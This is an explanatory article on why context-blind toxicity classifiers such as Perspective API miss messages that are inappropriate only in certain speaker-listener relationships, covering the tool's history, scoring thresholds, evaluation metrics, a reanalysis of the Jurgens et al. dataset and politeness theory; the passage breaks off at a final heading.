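# Why toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API miss messages that are inappropriate only in context

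## What does Perspective API score, and how does a score become a decision?

Perspective API is a free Google service that estimates how likely a reader is to find a piece of text toxic, as a score between 0 and 1. In *Your spouse needs professional help* (Jurgens, Seth and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged "You're so grown up now!" acceptable from a grandparent but not from an employee to a boss. Perspective API gives the message the same score in both cases because the score depends only on the text, not on who is speaking to whom.

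Google built Perspective API to catch abuse in comment sections, and researchers have since applied it to much subtler things. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, here toxic and not toxic, and it is context-blind if it sees only the text. A context-blind classifier can do fairly well on explicit toxicity, meaning abuse that a reader can recognise from the words alone (slurs, insults, threats, swearing at someone). It has a harder time with an inappropriate message, one that would offend the listener or make them uncomfortable given the relationship between the two people. That relationship, such as boss to employee or sibling to sibling, is the message's relationship context.

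### Origins, use and closure

The service comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that began in 2010 as a think tank called Google Ideas. For *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) interviewed people on the project and examined its documentation and code. They trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The staff concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and the tool's definition of toxicity still refers to people leaving a discussion.

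When Perspective API launched in 2017, moderators at The New York Times were reviewing an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper allowed comments on only about a tenth of its articles, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. A score for each comment would let moderators sort the comments and review them faster. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* credits the tool with helping the Times triple the number of articles open to comments.

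In February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective API was processing 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure as the peak, but Jigsaw later reported almost two billion uses a day and more than 1,000 partners. Hartmann and colleagues also searched for research that uses or studies the tool and found 241 papers. Of these, 83 mainly test Perspective API, often as a baseline, an existing system with which researchers compare a new one. Another 61 use it to evaluate large language models, 50 to measure abuse in online debate and 29 to filter training text for language models. The remaining 18 are critiques.

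Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this sort. It stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to study many past scores. After the closure, nobody outside Google will be able to score new messages unless Jigsaw releases the models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to do.

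### How the models learned to score

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Toxicity is the main "attribute", Jigsaw's word for a quality that Perspective API can score. When Rieder and Skop examined the service, six attributes had reached production: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw now lists "sexually explicit" with them. A separate experimental set, which grew out of 16 million comments moderated by New York Times staff, includes attributes such as "incoherent", "spam" and "likely to reject". Most research uses only the toxicity score.

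To make the training data, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments without seeing the conversation around them. The workers placed each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", following instructions that were somewhat looser than the public definition. In the early rounds that Rieder and Skop describe, at least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Jigsaw's later documentation, reprinted by the third-party moderation console ModsysML, says that three to ten people rate each comment and that the label is the share who called it toxic. If six out of ten do, the label is 0.6.

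The comments came from places such as Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue over articles, and The New York Times. Two of the collections are public. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes about 160,000 talk-page comments, rated by 5,000 crowd workers, and about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Most of these are presumably public exchanges between people who barely know each other, so the training data would include few comments from bosses to employees or between siblings teasing each other. Even for those, the raters did not know the relationship. The labels therefore lack the relationship context, as the input does, and adding it to the input would not have helped much without new ratings.

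A neural network then learned to predict the labels from the text. The early production version represented each word as a long list of numbers reflecting how people use it, and learned which words and combinations of words go with a high label. Rieder and Skop write that certain words add to the probability score. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor, a single multilingual model that still receives only the text but processes it as characters instead of whole words. It outperformed strong baselines in tests on disguised spellings, emoji-based hate, comments that mix languages and covert toxicity.

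### One request, from text to flag

When a reader submits a comment to a news site that uses Perspective API, the site's software sends Google the text and the attribute to be scored. The reply includes the model's summary score, which is 0.9 out of 1 for the example comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. The service can also return a score for each sentence of a longer comment, although Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that the published documentation omits. The documentation describes a field for context, such as the article or the comment to which the writer is replying, but marks it "coming soon" and states that sending context will not change a score.

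Perspective API gives every text a score, even when the model has little information to base a score on. In 2021 Jigsaw was exploring models that could give no score when they were likely to be wrong, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*.

Google's part ends with the reply. The site compares the score with a threshold that it has chosen for itself, and a score above the threshold makes the comment a flagged one. What happens next is again the site's choice. Coral's *Toxic Comments* page sets out the procedure in Talk, a comment system for publishers, where the default threshold is 0.8:

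- If the comment scores above the threshold, the writer gets a warning and a chance to revise it.
- If the revised comment scores below the threshold, it appears on the site as normal.
- If it still scores above, it goes to a queue, where a moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

A false alarm here briefly annoys the writer and takes some of a moderator's time. Jigsaw intended the API to be used this way and advises against fully automated moderation because the models will always make some mistakes. Studies that use Perspective API as a baseline usually have no moderator to review its flags, so the flag is the final decision and the choice of threshold matters more.

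The choice of threshold varies considerably between studies. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman and colleagues, 2020), a widely used test of whether language models produce toxic text, uses 0.5. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski and colleagues (2021) tuned the threshold to crowd workers' labels on a sample of tweets and arrived at 0.531. Others use 0.7 without tuning, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that many papers do not report their threshold.

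Jigsaw's guidance on thresholds, as ModsysML reprints it, depends on the purpose. It advises social scientists who study harassment to experiment with 0.7 or 0.9. Machine-learning researchers who want to filter toxic text out of their data should use 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. A site with few moderators might hold back only comments that score 0.9 or more, while a large publisher that reviews everything might spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) reports another recommendation from Perspective, 0.8. It also gives the example of Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the 2017 British general election, who received about 3,700 tweets during the campaign. Two of them scored above 0.8 and ten scored above 0.7, so lowering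 the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 multiplies the abuse he appears to have received by five.

### What the number means

Jigsaw presents the score as a likelihood, so a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten readers would consider the comment toxic. On this reading, the score doesn't measure how bad the comment is, and a mild insult that everybody recognises can outscore a vicious remark that half the readers miss. Gehman and colleagues likewise treat the score as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw calibrates its models, adjusting the raw outputs to match how often comments with a given output turn out to be toxic.

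The difficulty lies in the set of comments on which Jigsaw makes the adjustment. Hartmann and colleagues, citing its technical documentation from 2017, report that it normalises scores against a set in which half the comments are toxic and half are not. Hardly any real collection of messages looks like that. Take comments that score 0.7. In the balanced set, for every seven toxic comments at that score there are three non-toxic ones. Now suppose that only one comment in ten is toxic, so that there are nine non-toxic comments for each toxic one. For every seven toxic comments at 0.7 there are then 27 non-toxic ones instead of three, and the chance that a comment with this score is toxic is 7 in 34, or about 21%. In general, if s is the score and t is the true share of toxic comments, the probability is

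st / (st + (1 − s)(1 − t)),

which equals s only when t is one half. If 2% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability below 5%. The calculation assumes that toxic and non-toxic comments otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, which may well be false for a new kind of text.

To measure the gap directly, Vidgen and colleagues drew 1,000 tweets, spread evenly over the range of scores, from 8.93 million that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 election. Five trained annotators labelled them using Perspective's definition of toxicity. By majority vote, tweets that scored about 0.7 had a probability of about 0.2 of being toxic. That is close to the figure worked out above for one toxic comment in ten, but the agreement is weak evidence because the annotators were reluctant to call tweets toxic, which also lowers the probability. They also differed widely, with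 one finding only 12 toxic tweets in the 1,000 and another finding 103.

The same tweets show that scores can be misleading as probabilities but still useful for ranking. Vidgen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.899 for Perspective API. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic item scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The tool therefore ranks messages well for open abuse of politicians, and users can find a sensible cutoff by checking a sample by hand.

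A cutoff found this way may not suit another language, however. Nogara and colleagues translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. On average, a site with a fixed threshold would moderate four times as many tweets in the German version. A cutoff may also stop being suitable when the model changes. Jigsaw retrained its models from time to time without numbered versions that users could keep using. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that a later version moved about 10,000 of the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Two papers that both report a threshold of 0.7 may therefore have applied different standards.

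### Measuring the decisions

Once a threshold has turned scores into flags, researchers can compare the flags with human judgements. To define the usual measures for this comparison, suppose people have judged 100 messages and found 20 inappropriate and 80 acceptable. Suppose also that a classifier flags 10 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 20 |
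| Acceptable | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

- The base rate is the share of messages that really are inappropriate: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The flag rate is the share of all messages that the classifier flags: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are inappropriate: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of inappropriate messages that the classifier flags: 6 of 20, or 30%.
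- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it flags: 4 of 80, or 5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.40. It lies nearer the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier gets right. It is 82% here, only slightly better than the 80% that a classifier would get by never flagging anything. Saveski and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.82 for Perspective API on their tweets, with an F1 of 0.63. Two results with the same accuracy can reflect quite different success at finding the messages that matter, so studies of abuse tend to report precision, recall and F1 first.

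If the classifier picked its 10 messages at random, it would on average catch 2 of the 20 inappropriate ones, giving a precision of 20%, the same as the base rate, and a recall of 10%, the same as the flag rate. A precision of 60% is thus three times what chance would give in this set, but it would be no better than chance in a set where 60% of the messages were inappropriate. F1 can differ widely even between methods that can't tell one message from another. Flagging all 100 messages gives a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.33, while flagging 10 at random gives an F1 of 0.13.

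The 6 inappropriate messages that the classifier catches are 60% of the 10 flagged and 30% of the 20 inappropriate. Flag rate times precision always equals base rate times recall, because both products give the share of all messages that are both flagged and inappropriate. A reader who has three of these four numbers can calculate the fourth, such as the flag rate when a paper omits it. Lowering the threshold can add flags but never removes any, so recall and the false positive rate either rise or stay the same. Precision may rise or fall, depending on which messages score just below the old threshold.

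## How well does it find messages that are wrong only in some relationships?

Jurgens and colleagues tested Perspective API on messages that annotators had judged separately for different relationships, such as boss to employee and friend to friend. At a threshold of 0.7, it flagged about one in ten inappropriate messages and about the same share of acceptable ones, so it did roughly as well as chance. The test set left out most of the open abuse that the tool was built to catch, so the result is poor evidence of how well it catches such abuse.

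### The relationships and the question

The dataset covers 49 relationships in eight groups. They include family ties, friends and strangers, romantic partners past and present, colleagues, teammates, professional roles such as doctor and landlord, fans and their heroes, and rivals. Unequal relationships count once in each direction, so a boss speaking to a direct report is separate from a direct report speaking to a boss. Jurgens and colleagues began with lists of relationships from earlier research. Four annotators then discussed lines from films, social media and their own imagination, looking for missing relationships that would change how a line was judged.

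For each message and relationship, annotators first decided whether the speaker would plausibly say the message under normal circumstances. A doctor would not ask a patient to cook a hamburger, so annotators did not judge that pairing. Contrived situations, such as a teacher asking a student to repeat something offensive, did not count as normal. If the message was plausible, annotators then decided whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. They used their own views, and in ambiguous cases they considered how an average listener would react.

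The plausibility check affects what kind of offence the dataset can contain. Few people would expect a doctor to shout a slur at a patient, so an annotator would probably mark that pairing as implausible, which would remove it from the dataset. Perspective API would probably have flagged the slur. The judgements are also annotators' guesses about imagined scenes, not reports from real bosses or siblings about how they felt on hearing a message.

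### Where the messages came from

Random Reddit comments were poor material for the dataset because many don't resemble anything people say in conversation, and few change from fine to offensive depending on the speaker. Jurgens and colleagues therefore built the dataset in two phases, both of which favour messages whose appropriateness depends on the relationship.

In the first phase, four annotators wrote 401 messages that they thought would be appropriate in some relationships but not in others. The annotation website showed them Reddit comments for inspiration.

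For the second phase, the team went back to English-language Reddit comments, all from February 2018, and applied two filters. One was a classifier they had trained to tell conversational text, such as film dialogue, from ordinary Reddit comments. The other was Reddit's "controversial" mark, which usually goes to comments with many upvotes and many downvotes, whether or not they are offensive. These filters left 145,210 comments. A language model trained on early judgements then predicted which relationships each comment would be appropriate in, and the team kept comments with mixed predictions (apparently those predicted to be appropriate in at least 30% of relationships and inappropriate in at least 30%). Finally, the annotators skipped comments that did not look conversational or that seemed less dependent on context, such as those offensive in every relationship.

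The finished dataset has 12,236 judgements of 5,299 messages, and 4,647 of the judgements (38%) are "inappropriate". The share varies widely by relationship. In the training data, annotators found 72% of messages from a boss to a direct report inappropriate, compared with 13% of those between competitors.

### Five annotators, all of them authors

The five people who made all the judgements also wrote the paper. They preferred a small group to crowd workers because they could meet regularly and refine the task, especially how to tell an implausible message from an inappropriate one.

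In the second phase, two annotators judged a shared set of messages to check their consistency. Jurgens and colleagues report the annotators' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On whether a message was appropriate, alpha was 0.46, so they disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. This is below Krippendorff's cut-off, which the tutorial *Inter-Coder Agreement* puts at 0.667.

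The annotators then reviewed every disagreement together. In the slides for their talk on the paper, Jurgens and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different understandings of the message, followed by plain mistakes and then real disagreement about what is appropriate. Once the annotators had settled what each message meant, they revised their labels, and alpha rose to 0.92. Alpha for plausibility rose from 0.56 to 0.72.

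Jurgens and colleagues consider the later figures more reliable. An alpha of 0.92 is good evidence that two people who agree on what a message means will usually agree on whether it is appropriate. It is weaker evidence that a sixth person would give the same labels, because the annotators had just discussed the items on which they then agreed. After this exercise the two annotators worked on separate samples, so much of the dataset rests on one person's reading of each message. For those labels, the earlier figure of 0.46 may be closer to the true level of agreement, or a little low because the annotators had practised by then.

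The annotators also knew the purpose of the study, and an author who expects relationships to matter may be quicker to see a difference between them. Jurgens and colleagues acknowledge that the labels mainly reflect the annotators' values and may not hold in other cultures. They also note that the relationship is only one part of the context. Spouses may accept a remark in private that would be hurtful in public, and the dataset cannot record this difference.

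### The baseline and its result

Jurgens and colleagues split the dataset by message, so that all judgements of a message went into the same part, and set aside 2,029 judgements for testing. Each test item is a message paired with a relationship, but Perspective API received only the message. If the message scored above 0.7, the team counted it as flagged in every relationship. As a second baseline, they used random labels drawn in the same proportions as in the training data.

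| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.422 | 0.097 | 0.157 |
| Random labels | 0.436 | 0.368 | 0.399 |

The tool missed more than 90% of the inappropriate items. The random labels have nearly four times its recall and two and a half times its F1, but they also flag far more items, which raises both measures. Only precision allows a direct comparison, and the tool's precision is almost the same as that of the random labels.

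### The counts behind the percentages

Jurgens and colleagues do not report how many items the tool flagged or the base rate of the test set. The counts below are approximate, reconstructed from the figures they do report.

The precision of the random labels gives an estimate of how many test items are inappropriate. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proves that when items are flagged at random, precision on average equals the share of all items that are inappropriate. The random labels have a precision of 0.436, so about 885 of the 2,029 test items should be inappropriate. Perspective API had a recall of 0.097, which means it caught about 86 of them. Since 42.2% of the items it flagged were inappropriate, it flagged about 203 in total.

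| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 86 | 799 | 885 |
| Acceptable | 117 | 1,027 | 1,144 |
| Total | 203 | 1,826 | 2,029 |

The tool flagged 9.7% of the inappropriate items and about 10.3% of the acceptable ones. A random pick of 203 items would include 89 inappropriate ones on average, three more than the tool found. The tool's accuracy was about 55%, slightly below the 56% that a classifier would get by never flagging anything.

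The reconstruction depends on the base rate. If the test set had the same base rate as the whole dataset, 38%, the tool would come out slightly ahead of chance:

| | Base rate 43.6% | Base rate 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate items | 885 | 771 |
| Items flagged | 203 | 177 |
| Flagged correctly | 86 | 75 |
| Expected from the same number of random flags | 89 | 67 |
| Recall | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| False positive rate | 10.3% | 8.1% |

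The tool's precision is 42.2%, so it does better than chance when the base rate is below that and worse when it is above.

The higher base rate is more likely to be right. The random labels flagged roughly 750 test items, and the share of inappropriate items in a random sample of that size would seldom differ from the true base rate by more than three percentage points. Here it differs from 38% by nearly six. The other published figures also fit the higher rate. On the development set, a smaller part of the data used for tuning, the random labels had a precision of 0.43. If 43% or 44% of the items in the development and test sets are inappropriate, about 36% of the training items must be inappropriate for the whole dataset to average 38%. Random labels drawn in the training proportions would then flag about 36% of the test items, which agrees with their recall of 36.8%. The sets can differ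 in this way because some messages have a dozen or more judgements, and all the judgements of a message go into the same set.

The difference between the two columns is too small to show whether the tool has a slight advantage over chance. With about 200 flags, luck would typically move the precision by three or four points, so 42.2% is compatible with chance at either base rate. The true margin is probably wider, because Perspective API flags a message for every relationship in which it appears, so the 203 flags reflect a smaller number of separate decisions. A large advantage would probably still be visible in these data.

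Label errors could also have made the tool look less accurate than it is, since they bring the recall and the false positive rate closer together. They are unlikely to explain the whole result, because models trained on this dataset and given the relationship reach a precision above 0.6 on the same test items.

### Why F1 misleads here

On F1, Perspective API looks much worse than the random labels, but F1 gives little indication of whether the tool can tell these messages apart. For random flagging with base rate b and flag rate q, the results of van de Bijl and colleagues give an expected F1 of

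2bq / (b + q).

With a base rate of 0.436, this comes to:

- about 0.16 at Perspective API's own flag rate of 10%
- about 0.40 at a flag rate of 36.8%, as Jurgens and colleagues found for their random labels
- about 0.61 if the classifier flags everything.

None of these methods uses any information about the messages, yet the best F1 is nearly four times the worst. Perspective API's F1 of 0.157 is close to the first figure, so most of the gap between its score and that of the random labels comes from how rarely it flags messages.

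Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information always gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of inappropriate items. Doubling the number of random flags doubles the numerator on average but less than doubles the denominator, because the number of inappropriate items stays the same.

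A high F1 can therefore result from frequent flagging, and a good tool can have a low F1. A classifier that also flagged 203 of the test items but was right every time would catch 23% of the inappropriate items. Its F1 would be only 0.37, lower than that of the random labels, but a moderator would still find it very useful.

The threshold adds to the problem, because a lower one could well have raised the tool's F1, though without making it any better at separating inappropriate messages from acceptable ones. People usually set a threshold of 0.7 to avoid false alarms, accepting that some inappropriate messages will get through. Lipton and colleagues show that when scores are true probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that best F1, so it can never be above 0.5. Perspective scores are not true probabilities for this dataset, so the rule doesn't give the right threshold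 for it.

van de Bijl and colleagues argue that any new model should at least beat the best random flagger, whichever measure is in use, and that failing to do so is a major warning sign. On F1 the bar here is 0.61, which even the imaginary classifier with perfect precision would miss. For a tool that flags rarely, a better check is the recall minus the false positive rate. van de Bijl and colleagues show that this difference averages zero for random flagging at any rate. The imaginary classifier scores 0.23 on it. Perspective API scores about −0.01 if the base rate is 43.6% and 0.02 if it is 38%, so its poor showing does not depend on the choice of F1.

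### What counts in the tool's favour

Jurgens and colleagues thought Perspective API was unlikely to do well. They included it to gauge how much explicit toxicity the dataset contained, since some of the messages are inappropriate in every relationship. Its flag rate of about 10% is the relevant measure for that purpose, and it fits their description of the messages as overwhelmingly not explicitly toxic.

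The annotators skipped comments that were offensive in every relationship. These are often recognisable as abuse from the words alone, so the tool would have done best on many of them. The 9.7% recall is therefore for the harder messages that remained, and recall on everything offensive that people say to each other could be much higher. For example, if half of the inappropriate messages in a workplace were open abuse, of which the tool caught 80%, and the other half were like those in the test, its overall recall would be about 45%.

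The test also used a different standard from Jigsaw's. A question from a colleague can make the listener uncomfortable without being rude or likely to drive anyone out of a discussion, so a low score for it is correct by Jigsaw's definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out more generally that when a test set's labels stand for something other than toxicity, the result shows how closely Perspective API tracks that other thing, not how well it measures toxicity. This is a good defence against the charge that the tool fails at its intended task, but its flags were still about as useful as random ones for finding messages that are wrong only in some relationships.

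Jurgens and colleagues conclude more broadly that language software in social settings probably misses many offensive messages because it ignores relationships. Their baseline result supports the claim that a tool like Perspective API misses most messages that are inappropriate only in some relationships. A dataset selected for such messages can't show how common they are, but the team estimates from film dialogue that about 19% of acceptable lines would be inappropriate in a different relationship.

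The result also covers only one threshold, 0.7. Jurgens and colleagues report no AUC and no figures for other thresholds, so the scores may rank these messages slightly better than the flags at 0.7 suggest. Anyone who still has access to Perspective API could check this by scoring the messages, since Jurgens and colleagues have released the dataset. This would have to happen before Jigsaw closes the service, because Hartmann and colleagues did not archive scores for this dataset.

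## Why can no toxicity threshold work when acceptability depends on who speaks to whom?

No threshold could have classified these messages correctly, though one other than 0.7 might have given Perspective API a somewhat better result. The tool gives each message one score, so at any threshold it flags the message either for every speaker or for none. If a message is acceptable from a friend but inappropriate from a boss, the label must be wrong for one of them. The same is true of any classifier that uses only the text, however well it handles language, and of a human reader who sees only the text.

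Keeping the same toxicity score but setting a separate threshold for each relationship, perhaps a strict one for bosses and a lenient one for siblings, would not work because the order of messages from mild to offensive changes between relationships. Two messages from the dataset show this.

### The smallest possible error

A context-blind classifier gives message x the same score, s(x), in every relationship. Let p(x) be the share of relationships in which x is inappropriate, counting only those in which somebody would plausibly say it.

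- If the classifier flags x, it is wrong wherever x is acceptable, which is a share 1 − p(x) of the relationships.
- If it does not flag x, it is wrong wherever x is inappropriate, which is a share p(x).

The error on x is therefore at least

min(p(x), 1 − p(x)),

the smaller of the two shares. Moving the threshold can exchange one kind of error for the other, but it can't bring the error below this bound. Flagging x at random doesn't help either, because the expected error then lies somewhere between the two shares. The bound is zero for a message that is acceptable everywhere or inappropriate everywhere, and it reaches its maximum of one half when the relationships are evenly split.

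Jurgens and colleagues list "She is actually so attractive" as appropriate in 11 relationships, including sibling, classmate and best friend, and inappropriate in 9, including boss, colleague and teacher to student. For these 20 relationships, p is 9/20, or 45%, but the published list is only a sample of the judgements.

| | Flag the message | Don't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, out of 20 | 11 | 9 |
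| Recall | 100% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 0% |

In both columns, recall equals the false positive rate, as it does on average when uses are flagged at random. Ranking the uses by score is also no better than chance. An inappropriate use of this message can be paired with an acceptable one in 9 × 11 = 99 ways, and every pair is tied. AUC counts a tie as half a success, so the AUC for this message is exactly 0.5.

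The calculation treats all relationships as equally common. In practice, people mostly say things to listeners who will accept them, so the error can be much lower without the classifier being any more useful. Suppose friends say "She is actually so attractive" to each other 95 times for every 5 times a boss says it to an employee. A classifier that never flags the remark is wrong only 5% of the time, but it misses every inappropriate use.

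Some messages reveal the relationship between speaker and listener. "Pull your car over!" usually comes from a police officer, and a message that begins "Mom" usually comes from a child. A context-blind classifier could learn to use such clues, and if only one relationship is plausible for a text, the bound is zero. The bound matters for the many short remarks that almost anybody could make.

### A separate threshold for each relationship

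A company that runs its own chat system may know who manages whom, so it could apply different thresholds to the same Perspective score. For a single message such as "She is actually so attractive", both labels are right if the boss's threshold is below the message's score and the friend's is above it.

The trouble starts with another message, "How would you know?", which Jurgens and colleagues also list as appropriate in 11 relationships and inappropriate in 9. Parents and bosses differ on both messages:

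| | Parent to child | Boss to direct report |
|---|---|---|
| "She is actually so attractive." | Acceptable | Inappropriate |
| "How would you know?" | Inappropriate | Acceptable |

Let a be the score of "She is actually so attractive" and k the score of "How would you know?". To get both parent labels right, the parent's threshold must be at least a but below k, which requires a < k. To get both boss labels right, the boss's threshold must be at least k but below a, which requires k < a. Both inequalities can't hold, so at least one of the four labels will be wrong whatever the scores and thresholds are.

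Many labels in the dataset rest on one person's reading, and some look odd. For example, "How would you know?" is labelled acceptable from a friend and a best friend but inappropriate from an old friend. But the contradiction does not depend on all four judgements in the proof being correct, because other relationships produce it too. Twelve relationships appear in the lists for both messages. Colleagues and police officers have the same pair of labels as bosses, and children speaking to their parents have the same pair as parents. Each of the three relationships in the boss's group conflicts with both in the parent's group, which gives six conflicts.

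A separate threshold for each relationship still removes most of the errors in this example. The twelve relationships and two messages make 24 judgements. The best single threshold, which flags neither message, gets 9 wrong, and the best set of separate thresholds gets only 2 wrong. This comparison overstates the benefit, because it allows twelve thresholds for just two messages. With more messages, a single ranking of messages by score would have to suit every relationship on every pair of messages, so it would have more chances to fail.

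A single toxicity score can work across relationships only if their sets of acceptable messages are nested, meaning that for any two relationships, everything acceptable in the stricter one is also acceptable in the more lenient one. If the sets are nested, the score can be the number of relationships in which a message is inappropriate, and each relationship has a threshold that sorts all messages correctly. If any two sets are not nested, each of those two relationships accepts a message that the other rejects, which leads to the contradiction above.

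The norms of real relationships seem to be partly nested. Jurgens and colleagues found that much of what is appropriate in professional roles, such as doctor or landlord, is also appropriate between friends or romantic partners, but not the reverse. A lower threshold for doctors than for friends would therefore make sense, but would leave some errors.

### Power, distance and the weight of an act

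Politeness theory helps explain both the nesting and its limits. The most influential version in linguistics is Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which compares Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English. They start from "face", the public self-image that people want to keep. Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* explains that face consists of a wish for others' approval and a wish to be free of interference. Criticism threatens the wish for approval, and a request threatens the wish for freedom.

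Brown and Levinson give the weight of such an act x, performed by a speaker S towards a hearer H, as

W(x) = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R(x).

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the rank of the act, or how serious an imposition it is in their culture. *Reconsidering power and distance* (Spencer-Oatey, 1996) quotes the definitions. Distance is the same in both directions. Power is the degree to which the hearer can impose their own plans and self-image at the speaker's expense, so it changes when the two people swap roles.

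The formula is meant to predict how politely a speaker will phrase something. A light act can be blunt ("Wash the dishes"), while a heavier one calls for "Could you do the dishes?" or a hint about whether there are any clean dishes, to use Dimitrova-Galaczi's examples. It says nothing directly about when a listener takes offence, but a small extra assumption connects the two. Suppose the wording of x is polite enough for an act of weight m(x), and the listener takes offence if the actual weight is greater. The message is then inappropriate when D + P + R(x) > m(x), which can be rearranged as

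R(x) − m(x) > −(D + P).

The left side of the formula depends only on the message, so it could serve as a context-blind score. The right side depends only on the relationship, so it could serve as a separate threshold for each relationship. If the formula held exactly, using these thresholds would produce no errors.

The annotators often found "You made a mistake there" inappropriate when the listener had higher status. To use invented numbers, suppose R is 3 and the blunt wording is polite enough for a weight of up to 6. Between siblings, D + P might be 1, so the weight is 4 and the remark causes no offence. From an employee to a boss, D + P might be 5, so the weight is 8 and it does. A separate threshold for each relationship, applied to the same score, gets both cases right.

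The formula also suggests why a text-only model usually can't infer the relationship from a message's politeness. In *Derivative hypotheses*, a chapter of the same book, Brown and Levinson note that an utterance reflects an act's estimated risk but doesn't necessarily show whether distance, power or rank is the main cause. A very careful request might be a small favour asked of a boss or a large one asked of a friend.

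### What the evidence does to the formula

Researchers have found several ways the formula fails, not all of which matter for thresholds. *The effect of extralinguistic variables on verb selection in Italian requests* (Staszkiewicz, Czerwionka and Concu, 2024) describes a 1992 comparison of Korean and American speakers by Holtgraves and Yang. Power, distance and imposition all predicted how people made requests, but their effects were not simply additive. The more a request imposed, the less power and distance mattered. In the 2024 paper's own Italian data, the effects of distance and imposition likewise depended on the other factors.

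Separate thresholds can still work despite failures of this kind. They require only that messages rank in the same order of weight in every relationship, and many formulas other than simple addition preserve that order. For example, even if a boss's power makes less difference to a large request than to a small one, the large request can still be the weightier of the two in every relationship.

In *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, Song (2017) found no statistically significant effect of imposition on how much politeness speakers with American, East Asian and Latin American backgrounds thought a situation required. Imposition is the only one of the formula's three factors that comes from the message itself, so without it, a score that ignores context could measure only the wording. However, a non-significant result is weak evidence that an effect is absent, and Holtgraves and Yang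 did find one.

Distance may also be several things at once. Spencer-Oatey finds that researchers have used the word for social similarity, frequency of contact, length of acquaintance, familiarity, like-mindedness and liking. Two people can be close in one of these senses and distant in another, as when colleagues who have worked together for years dislike each other. If the acceptability of one message depends mainly on liking and that of another on familiarity, which message is more acceptable can change from one relationship to the next.

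Power is less simple than the formula implies, too. Since distance is the same in both directions, a given message should be safer from the more powerful person. The training data of Jurgens and colleagues fit this prediction in families but not in most professional roles:

| Speaker with more power | Messages inappropriate | Speaker with less power | Messages inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle or aunt | 36% | Niece or nephew | 54% |
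| Grandparent | 39% | Grandchild | 43% |
| Mentor | 43% | Mentee | 48% |
| Boss | 72% | Direct report | 68% |
| Teacher | 62% | Student | 51% |
| Doctor | 47% | Patient | 40% |
| Lawyer | 54% | Client | 37% |

These shares are only suggestive because the annotators did not judge the same messages in both directions, and some groups are small (40 judgements for patients and 41 for clients). One plausible explanation is that power makes blunt instructions easier to excuse but personal remarks worse. An employee can't easily tell a boss to stop commenting on people's looks. *Redefining Toxicity* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) describes a similar case, a flirtatious joke that the speaker thinks is harmless but the listener finds inappropriate because of the difference in power between them.

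A site could use a lower toxicity threshold for a relationship in which standards are generally stricter. That would not work if a difference in power made some messages more acceptable and others less, because the order of the messages from most to least acceptable would then change.

### Teasing and taboo topics

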